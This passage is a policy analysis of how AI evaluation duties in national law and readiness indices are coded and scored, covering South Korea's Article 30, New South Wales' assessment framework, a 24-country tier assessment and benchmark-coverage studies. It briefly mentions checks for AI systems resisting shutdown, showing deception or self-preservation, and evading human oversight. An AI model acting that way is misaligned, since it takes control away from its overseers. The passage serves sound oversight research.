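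Each provision needs two entries for legal force, one for whether the document is binding and one for how the provision is worded. A binding statute may contain provisions that only encourage an action. Most of the 94 provisions in the study that are worded as requirements are in documents that are not binding law, such as Japan's guideline on buying generative AI. A coder would overstate that guideline's legal force by looking only for the word "must", and would miss how firmly it is written by looking only at the type of document.

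The study next records who has to act, which may be a provider, a public authority or a deployer, which uses the model or system in its own work. For testing provisions, it then records the kind of test, when it happens, who performs it, whether that party is independent, and what the test examines. If a text requires a safety test before release and a yearly audit afterwards, the study creates two records, each with its own timing.

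The published list of fields has none for a test's pass mark or the consequence of failing, so nobody could use the coded fields to recount the provisions that omit them. Anyone who repeats the exercise should add both fields and record the penalty for skipping a test separately from the consequence of failing it, because a duty such as Article 55 of the AI Act may carry a penalty only for skipping the test.

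### Recording what is missing

If a country has no entry under "evaluation", a reader cannot tell whether the researchers found nothing or never looked. The study therefore recorded each *confirmed absence* as a separate finding. Researchers could enter one only after they had examined every type of source for that jurisdiction and sent the results to an outside expert who knew of no further text. If the search was incomplete, they entered "coverage uncertain".

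The search found no qualifying text in South Africa. The only candidate, a draft national policy, had been withdrawn in April 2026. Recording the search distinguishes South Africa from countries the study did not cover.

A finding that a provision is absent is still weaker evidence than a provision that anyone can read, because a better search might overturn it and because it depends on the study's definitions. For example, the study counts a reporting duty only if it covers incidents that caused serious harm, so a country that required reports only of near misses would appear to have no reporting duty.

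The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Twenty jurisdictions and four subject areas give only 80 combinations, so the absences cannot each represent a country without rules in one area. The researchers seem to have counted absences document by document, so a country with many documents can have many absences in an area that one of its other laws covers. The better figure for gaps in national law is the 25 empty cells in the summary table by jurisdiction, which has separate rows for some regions.

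The table also needs checking against the text, because it shows Taiwan with provisions on evaluation, while the text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions that have none. Depending on which is right, sixteen or seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules on evaluating general-purpose AI.

### Many provisions, few duties

Of the study's 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, or about 4 percent. Across the whole dataset, which also covers risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting, 22 percent of provisions are binding. Governments have evidently been much more willing to ban a use of AI by law than to require a test by law.

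Only four of the six binding provisions impose a test or check on anyone:

- Article 55 of the AI Act, on developers of models with systemic risk
- the European Commission's assessment, before sale, of certain systems built on general-purpose models
- a Brazilian judicial resolution that requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts
- Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act

The remaining two set up institutions without requiring them to evaluate anything. Of the 136 provisions, 23 are of this kind. They create safety institutes, sandboxes, standards programmes or test software but require no testing. In its 2026 strategy, for instance, Canada promises to expand its safety institute but does not require developers to deal with it.

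Only 30 provisions allow an independent assessor, while 90 allow self-assessment, and independent assessors are mostly involved at certification, seldom during development. Deployers, the companies that use AI, have testing duties in 43 provisions, slightly more than the 40 for providers, the companies that build it. Testing by deployers suits risks that depend on how a customer uses a model, but it suits dangerous capabilities less well, because a hospital or bank that buys access to a model can't easily find out whether it would help someone make a weapon.

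The researchers also coded the powers of 144 public bodies. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, the four with enforcement powers are the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. The AI Office remains the only evaluation body that can act on its findings, but neither it nor any of the others has an explicit duty to watch for breaches of the prohibitions in the dataset. Where a text assigns that job to an outside body, that body is an older institution such as a court, the police or a purchasing ministry.

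### Four families of approach

Schwab and colleagues group the jurisdictions by what pushes developers to test. In the EU, it is a binding legal duty. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose similar duties, but none has passed, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form.

In the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, the state builds the capacity and carries out the evaluations, and developers take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish methods and leave companies to decide whether to use them. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on what the paper calls borrowed authority, where enforceable duties come from a body that already had power over the party concerned, such as a government over its agencies and suppliers or a supervisor over licensed firms.

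The Australian state of New South Wales supplies 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. A government circular, rather than a statute, makes its AI Assessment Framework mandatory for every state agency that develops, buys or uses AI, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. Suppliers have no direct duty under the framework, but an agency must complete the assessment to buy their products. It will need the supplier's help to answer some of the questions, such as whether the system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Only four provisions in the whole dataset cover testing whether a system stays controllable, and three of them are from New South Wales.

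The state redesigned the framework in 2026. Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* explains that the old version could take more than 40 hours and asked agencies to rate their own risk, while the new one calculates the rating from their answers. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* puts the new assessment time at under 30 minutes. Built-in scoring should make ratings more consistent between agencies. But nobody can test in half an hour whether an AI agent resists being shut down, so the reliability of the answer depends on the evidence the agency already has. The framework sends the highest-risk systems to independent review, where reviewers could ask for that evidence.

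The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws, began regulating AI through its data protection rules. Regulation 10 of those rules, introduced in 2023, covers AI systems that process personal data and restricts the use of high-risk ones, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026). Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* lists the conditions for using high-risk systems, which include having the system certified under the data protection commissioner's scheme and appointing an "Autonomous Systems Officer". The commissioner could set up this scheme without a new AI law because the office already had the power to accredit certification bodies.

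The DIFC rules are awkward to code one provision at a time. The study records the restrictions in the binding regulation as prohibitions and the separate certification framework as non-statutory guidance. None of the six binding provisions on evaluation therefore comes from the DIFC, although a company there may be unable to use a high-risk system lawfully without a certificate. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* reports that in 2026 the DIFC consulted on adding a Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification. If it is adopted, part of the certification scheme would probably be recorded as binding, even if little changed for companies.

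The families overlap. Japan is in the family where the state evaluates, but its firmest testing rules come from government procurement, which is also how New South Wales influences suppliers. South Korea is harder to place. If Article 30 is a binding duty on developers, it belongs in the same family as the EU, but the paper's description of that family mentions only the EU.

### Coding Article 30 from start to finish

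The table codes the paragraph of Article 30 addressed to companies. It uses the study's fields and adds two, for the pass mark and the consequence.

| Question | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text qualify? | Yes | The Act defines generative AI |
| Type of document | Binding law | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| Strength of wording | Encouragement | Companies must "endeavour" |
| Party | Provider | Companies that develop or provide high-impact AI |
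| Kind of test | Verification or certification | The company may choose |
| Stage | Before release | "In advance" |
| Assessor | Not specified | Certification suggests an outside body; verification need not |
| Pass mark | None | Left to whatever scheme the company uses |
| Consequence | None | The ministry's powers cover other articles |

The strength of the wording is the difficult entry to fill in, because a company that "must endeavour" to get a certificate can comply without getting one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* reads the same wording in Article 35 as not making impact assessments mandatory.

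The study's rule for weak wording does not settle whether Article 30 is enforceable. The rule counts a "should" as enforceable if the body that issued the text has enforcement powers. The Ministry of Science and ICT has such powers, so a coder who applied the rule mechanically would mark Article 30 as enforceable. But the ministry's power to investigate covers only certain duties in Articles 31, 32 and 34, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems. The ministry can order a company to stop providing high-impact AI that lacks a risk plan or human oversight, but it cannot issue such an order because a company lacks a certificate. A better rule would count a "should" as enforceable only if the body can enforce that particular provision.

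Relying on commentary could have produced a different mistake. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, quotes the wording on certification but attributes it to Article 31, apparently in error. Because part of Article 31 carries a fine, a coder who copied the reference might have recorded a fine for the certification provision, which has no penalty. This is a good reason to accept only the legal text.

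In the body of their paper, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 as one of two binding provisions that impose an evaluation on the party that built the model. In the abstract, they write that "outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". Both cannot be right. The totals depend on how one reads the article:

| Reading of Article 30 | All provisions | In binding law | Impose a test | Impose one on a developer |
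|---|---|---|---|---|
| A binding duty, as in the body of the paper | 136 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Encouragement within a binding law, as the abstract implies | 136 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside the study's subject | 135 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The middle reading fits the wording best. There is also a case for leaving Article 30 out. High-impact AI is defined by its area of use, so even a simple program that sorts CVs can qualify. If the EU's rules for high-risk systems are not specific enough to general-purpose AI to count, it is hard to see why Article 30 should count. Because the definition depends on use, the article may also never apply to the developer of a large model that other companies build into their products.

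The share of provisions in binding law falls only slightly, from 4.4 to 3.7 percent at most. But the number of jurisdictions that legally require developers to test their models falls from two to one, which removes the only example of such a duty outside the EU. A government looking for a precedent would care far more about losing that example than about the change in percentage.

Article 32 obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess the models' risks. The study counts this duty under risk assessment because the article does not specify a test. A coder who thought such risks can't be assessed without testing might count it as an evaluation duty too, and South Korea would then have a binding one after all.

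The Brazilian resolution raises a similar problem, because the paper's text treats it as binding while its reference list labels it "soft law", meaning rules without full legal force. If that label is correct and Article 30 is only encouragement, only two binding provisions require a test, and both are in EU law.

### How far to trust the counts

Provision counts depend on how drafters divide their texts. Five testing duties may produce one record if a statute puts them in a single article, but five records if a guide spreads them over short sections. If New South Wales had put its thirteen provisions into one section, the study's total would have been 124 instead of 136, though agencies would have had the same duties. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts show where rules are dense and don't measure how strong the obligations are.

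Adding up the records also gives each the same weight, although one duty like Article 55, backed by large fines, may do more to make developers test than fifty recommendations. Weighting the provisions would not solve this, because somebody would have to decide how many recommendations equal one fine. It is safer to report the binding duties one by one, as in the list of four above, and to use the totals only for broad patterns.

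Only six of the 136 provisions are binding, so small coding errors matter. Suppose two people coded all 136 independently and disagreed only about the legal force of two of the binding ones. They would agree on 98.5 percent of the provisions but disagree on a third of the six that the main finding depends on. Any check on the coding should therefore report agreement on the binding provisions separately.

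In this study, a second researcher had to validate only records marked as low-confidence, and none were marked that way at publication. An AI model helped produce 471 of the 587 records, and the researcher responsible checked each one against the original text. Nobody on the team read Korean at the level the study required, so they used machine translation, translated the result back to look for errors, and consulted experts. That process could lose the difference between "must" and "must endeavour", but the contradiction may instead come from different drafts of a working paper. Outsiders cannot easily find out which explanation is right, because the public dataset lists the documents, bodies and definitions but not the coded provisions, which other researchers can request.

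The results also go out of date quickly. The researchers stopped collecting on July 30, and a week later New South Wales issued a new policy with mandatory rules on AI for its agencies (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*).

The most serious limit of this method is that a legal text does not show what people do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though none of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's AI guidance is not a statute either, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Companies may therefore comply closely with a weakly worded text, while a regulator may never use a power that looks strong on paper.

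Researchers would need different evidence to find out, such as interviews, inspection records and contracts. For Article 30, they could ask how many providers of high-impact AI have obtained a certificate and how often public bodies have chosen a certified product over a cheaper uncertified one. If nearly every provider had a certificate, the article would matter more than its wording suggests.

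## Scoring countries' readiness and capacity

Counts of legal provisions cover only what legal texts require. Readiness scores can also include institutes, research, published test results and enforcement, so they should better indicate whether a government could get an AI system tested. But most of them record whether an institution or scheme exists and include little about how much testing it has done.

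### How a score is built

To score a country's readiness, researchers divide readiness into dimensions, such as institutions or technical evaluation, and break each dimension into indicators they can check. They set rules for what counts as evidence, such as whether a news report is enough, and convert the evidence into points or tiers. To get a single figure per country, they must also choose weights and a way of combining the results, usually an average.

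In their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao and colleagues publish these choices in unusual detail. They assessed 24 countries in six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability, including for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building

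The dimensions contain 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, for a total of 3,120 answers. One question is whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.

The researchers could use news coverage to find leads, but they had to base their answers on primary sources such as laws, official announcements and standards catalogues. They counted only rules that specifically addressed AI, which excluded general data-protection law. EU regulations counted for France, Germany and Italy. The researchers recorded laws and institutions as they stood on August 31, 2026. For enforcement and other actions, they accepted records from January 1, 2024 to that date, and they did not treat the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone had carried it out.

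On each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. The tier depends on which combination of questions is answered "yes", not on how many. Qiao and colleagues describe countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They give no country an overall score or rank.

### The example of independent verification

Indicator 3.3 concerns independent verification and continued checks after deployment. It has six questions:

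1. Does the law require some AI systems to undergo assessment by a third party or an authority before use?
2. Is there an official or officially recognised evaluation or certification scheme, even a voluntary one?
3. Does the national accreditation body cover the certification of AI management systems?
4. Has any organisation in the country obtained an AI certificate?
5. Does a law or official scheme require supervision or reassessment after deployment?
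6. Since 2024, has an authority or official programme published its conclusions on a specific system or organisation?

| Tier | "Yes" answers needed |
|---|---|
| S | 1, 5 and 6, plus either 2 or 3 |
| A | Either 1 or 2, plus either 5 or 6 |
| B | Any one of 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 |
| C | 4 |
| D | The country does not qualify for tier C |

A country with a voluntary scheme that has published a single certificate reaches tier A. A country whose law makes outside assessment compulsory stays in tier B if it has no later supervision and has published no findings. This is partly reasonable, because an unused law doesn't protect anyone. But a country can reach tier A without requiring any company to submit to a test.

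The United Kingdom seems to earn at least an A because its AI Security Institute, an official programme, has published findings on named models, though it tests only by agreement. China might reach S because its regulator assesses public chatbots before release and publishes a list of those that pass, although the assessment mainly covers content.

Tier B requires even less, only that the accreditation body covers certifiers of AI management systems, who may never test a product.

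Indicator 2.4, on deployment controls, covers what happens when a system fails, which none of the six questions addresses. One of its questions is whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

### What the 24 countries have in place

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
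| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Incident response and recovery | About 40% |
| Red-teaming, system-level testing and auditing | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and deployment controls | About a fifth |

About 16 countries have stable arrangements for standards, but only about five have them for controlling what companies deploy. Schwab and colleagues similarly found that governments outside the EU have little power to act on a bad test result.

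Some of the higher scores overstate governments' capacity. A country can reach tier A on standards by adopting an international standard unchanged, joining the ISO/IEC committee on AI as a participating member and publishing a work plan. It can reach tier A on red-teaming if its companies and universities have published adversarial tests of specific models and evaluations of whole systems or agents. The home country of a large developer can therefore score well on red-teaming even if its regulator employs no testers.

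Taking part in a joint international evaluation counts towards the indicators on safety research, benchmarks and international participation. The answer is "yes" whether an institute ran the models or only translated the questions. The PAAI framework was designed to capture this difference.

High-income countries did better overall. The upper-middle-income group and the combined group of poorer countries had similar results. But the poorer group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so a change in one country's tier moves the group's result on an indicator by 33 percentage points.

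### A rubric for scoring policy documents

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, published in August 2026, offers a rubric that produces an overall score. The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories. A rater collects a government's laws, strategies, guidance and budget commitments up to a fixed date and scores them from 1 to 5 on each sub-criterion. A 1 means that a proper search found nothing, a 3 means that there is a concrete but incomplete provision, and a 5 means that the provision is fully specified. The rater must cite the text behind every score.

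The criterion for institutional capacity covers a dedicated oversight body, its independence and legal authority, its resources and expertise, and coordination between agencies. On resources, a policy that only acknowledges the need for money and experts gets a 2. A policy that provides dedicated funding and requires technical, legal and ethical expertise gets a 4. A 5 requires substantial, protected, long-term funding and plans to recruit, keep and train staff. Raters judge the documents, so a government could get a 5 before hiring any staff.

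Resources also carry very little weight. Each category makes up a fifth of the total, institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, and resources are one of its four parts, so their weight is 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. A government that went from 1 to 5 on resources would raise its overall score by about 0.03 points. A regulator without money or experts could not run any tests, but this shortage would barely change the overall score. The framework's guidance, however, is to start with the results for each category and criterion.

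If raters cannot tell from the available evidence whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and spread its weight over the others. This is fairer than treating every missing document as a missing policy, but it can raise the score of a government that keeps documents secret. A government that scores 3 on resources and 5 on the other three parts of institutional capacity averages 4.5. If raters could not get the documents on its resources, it would average 5. Raters must also report what share of the items they could score, which would alert a careful reader to missing evidence.

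The rubric has had only a small trial. On legal force alone, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act score 5, and Singapore's voluntary governance framework scores 2. Nobody has yet published scores for a complete set of national documents, so there is no figure for how well raters agree. The framework recommends that raters score separately and then calculate weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance and gives more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

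Even in the trial, a second rater could reasonably choose a lower score for South Korea's legal force. A 5 requires "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties", but the country's fines are small and the ministry is not imposing them yet.

### Three larger indices

The AGILE Index, the Global Index on Responsible AI and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index cover more countries. The table follows the descriptions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

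| Index | Coverage | Evidence and subjects | Where testing could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index, 2025 | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Policy documents, governance practices, research output, exposure to risk | As a governance practice or as research |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | 135 countries and jurisdictions, 38 indicators | Policy and its implementation, civil society, enabling conditions, government use of AI | As evidence that a policy is working |
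| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 governments | Government capacity, technology sector, data infrastructure, skills | As part of general government capacity |

None of the three indices focuses on testing. Oxford Insights' index is the furthest from it because it measures whether a government can use AI for public benefit. A country with good data, skilled officials and strong technology companies could score well without a laboratory that can test a model. The Global Index on Responsible AI is probably the most useful here because it collects evidence of implementation as well as policy.

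Readiness indices also disagree with one another. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven leading indices in which the average correlation was only 33 to 47 percent. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, one index accounts for about 11 to 22 percent of the variation in another. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the indices measure different things, but it also lets a government quote whichever index rates it highest.

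### When an average hides a missing link

A test affects the public only if several steps work in turn. Suppose a researcher scores three invented countries from 0 to 10 on each of five steps:

| Step | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to test | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Defined test and pass mark | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Qualified, independent testers | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Facilities, staff and access | 9 | 5 | 10 |
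| Consequence of failure | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **7.2** | **5.6** | **6.8** |
| **Lowest score** | **1** | **5** | **2** |

Ranking the countries by average score gives the order A, C, B. Ranking them by their weakest step reverses it to B, C, A. Country A requires good tests and can carry them out, but almost nothing happens when a system fails one. If the country bought more computers and its score for facilities rose to 10, its average would rise to 7.4, but faulty systems would still stay on sale.

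Judging a country by its lowest score has faults too. Improvements in other areas don't raise the result, and one doubtful judgement can decide it. If a second rater gave Country B a 2 for its test and pass mark, B's average would fall only from 5.6 to 5.0, but its lowest score would fall from 5 to 2, level with Country C.

The order can change again if the scores stand for probabilities. Suppose a 9 means the step works nine times out of ten, and the steps are independent. The chance that all five work is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 5.8 percent, in Country A, 5.4 percent in Country B and 6.5 percent in Country C. All three would let through more than 90 percent of faulty systems, and Country B, which ranked first by weakest link, would do slightly worse than the others. A government that wants to know what to fix should therefore look at the separate scores.

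Qiao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not averaging scores, so readers of their country chart can check whether a country that does well on red-teaming and verification also has working deployment controls.

### How much of the law existing tests cover

Another way to measure capacity is to compare existing tests with what the law covers, rather than scoring governments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names capabilities, such as autonomy, and tendencies, such as bias, that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) classifies 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies they test. Large developers commonly report results on five of the six benchmarks.

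Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers used that model to label the whole collection.

More than half of the questions tested models' tendency to state falsehoods. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

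When Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions under the Code's four systemic risks, 88.2 percent fell under harmful manipulation and 0.4 percent under loss of control. The first figure is much too high because the labelling treated a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question as a sign of hallucination, and the grouping counted hallucination as manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The figure for loss of control is also inflated. Of its 844 questions, 813 concerned misalignment with human values, and most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

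The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SecureBio, a benchmark for biological risks, but it was not among the six. Britain's institute also tests for dangerous capabilities with its own methods. The zeros therefore show that general benchmarks alone cannot support a claim of compliance, but suitable tests may still exist. The counts for rare subjects are also uncertain. Only 17 questions were on weapons, and a random sample of 597 questions would contain an average of 0.05 of them, so the agreement figures give almost no indication of how well the model recognises such questions.

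A later project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), starts from the risks and looks for tests that fit them. The researchers chose 19 public benchmarks as evidence on the four systemic risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from them. They scored the models on altered versions of each item because a model may have seen the original in training. Four alterations change the wording, style or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. A fifth places the request in an invented workplace, with documents and pressure to finish the task.

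Scores are out of 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour. Users can view each model's average score or its worst-case score, which averages the lowest score on each item. The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average 72.4, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50.3 and Llama's is 35.8.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that responds safely to each of five versions 90 percent of the time, independently, will respond safely to all five only 59 percent of the time. A human reviewer also judged that 17 percent of a sample of altered items, and a third of those on manipulation, no longer tested the original harm. The worst case is still the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

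The dashboard turns scores into grades from F- to A+, but the project set these bands itself and they have no legal force. Emmerson and colleagues say the tool is not meant to certify a model as safe or compliant. Their survey of 21 users suggests this warning is needed. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Readers of country scores may well have the same difficulty.

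### Sponsors, public documents and missing numbers

The people who choose the criteria may have an interest in the result. People from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and from Chinese research institutions wrote the 24-country assessment, and China is one of the countries assessed. One of those institutions, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, publishes a safety benchmark of the kind that counts towards a country's tier. To reach tier S for laws and policies, a country needs rules on AI-generated content and general AI rules, which may come from a government department, and China has both. The criteria are defensible, because departmental rules can bind companies as firmly as a statute, and a co-lead from the University of Cambridge and other foreign experts took part. The assessment also doesn't rank countries, so there is less to gain from choosing favourable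 criteria.

Albayaydh and Flechais describe a model for scoring national cybersecurity capacity that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Its scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars in aid, so the countries assessed also have an interest in the results. The assessors rely mainly on workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups. A country can get credit for an awareness campaign without any evidence of how many people it reached. Jordan has a data-protection law, but a domestic worker filmed there by a smart camera may not know that the camera sends pictures to a phone, or where to complain. Similarly, a country can have a certification scheme for hiring software even if rejected applicants cannot find out how the software performed.

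Assessments that use public documents favour governments that publish a lot. In the 24-country assessment, "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the listed sources. Qiao and colleagues warn that the arrangement may exist anyway, but a "no" still lowers the country's tier. Classified tests, such as those the American centre can run with developers, leave little public evidence to count. The methodology does not report how often two researchers gave the same answers for the same country.

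Figures on staff, budgets and completed tests would be more useful than another index. One of the 130 questions is whether dedicated funding for AI governance is public, and a small grant would get the same "yes" as the British institute's whole budget. Another is whether there is a permanent body or a dedicated position, so one official can count as much as a hundred. No question covers how many systems a government body has tested. Two countries could both be in tier A for red-teaming even if one had tested 40 of the 50 models released there in a year and the other had tested two.
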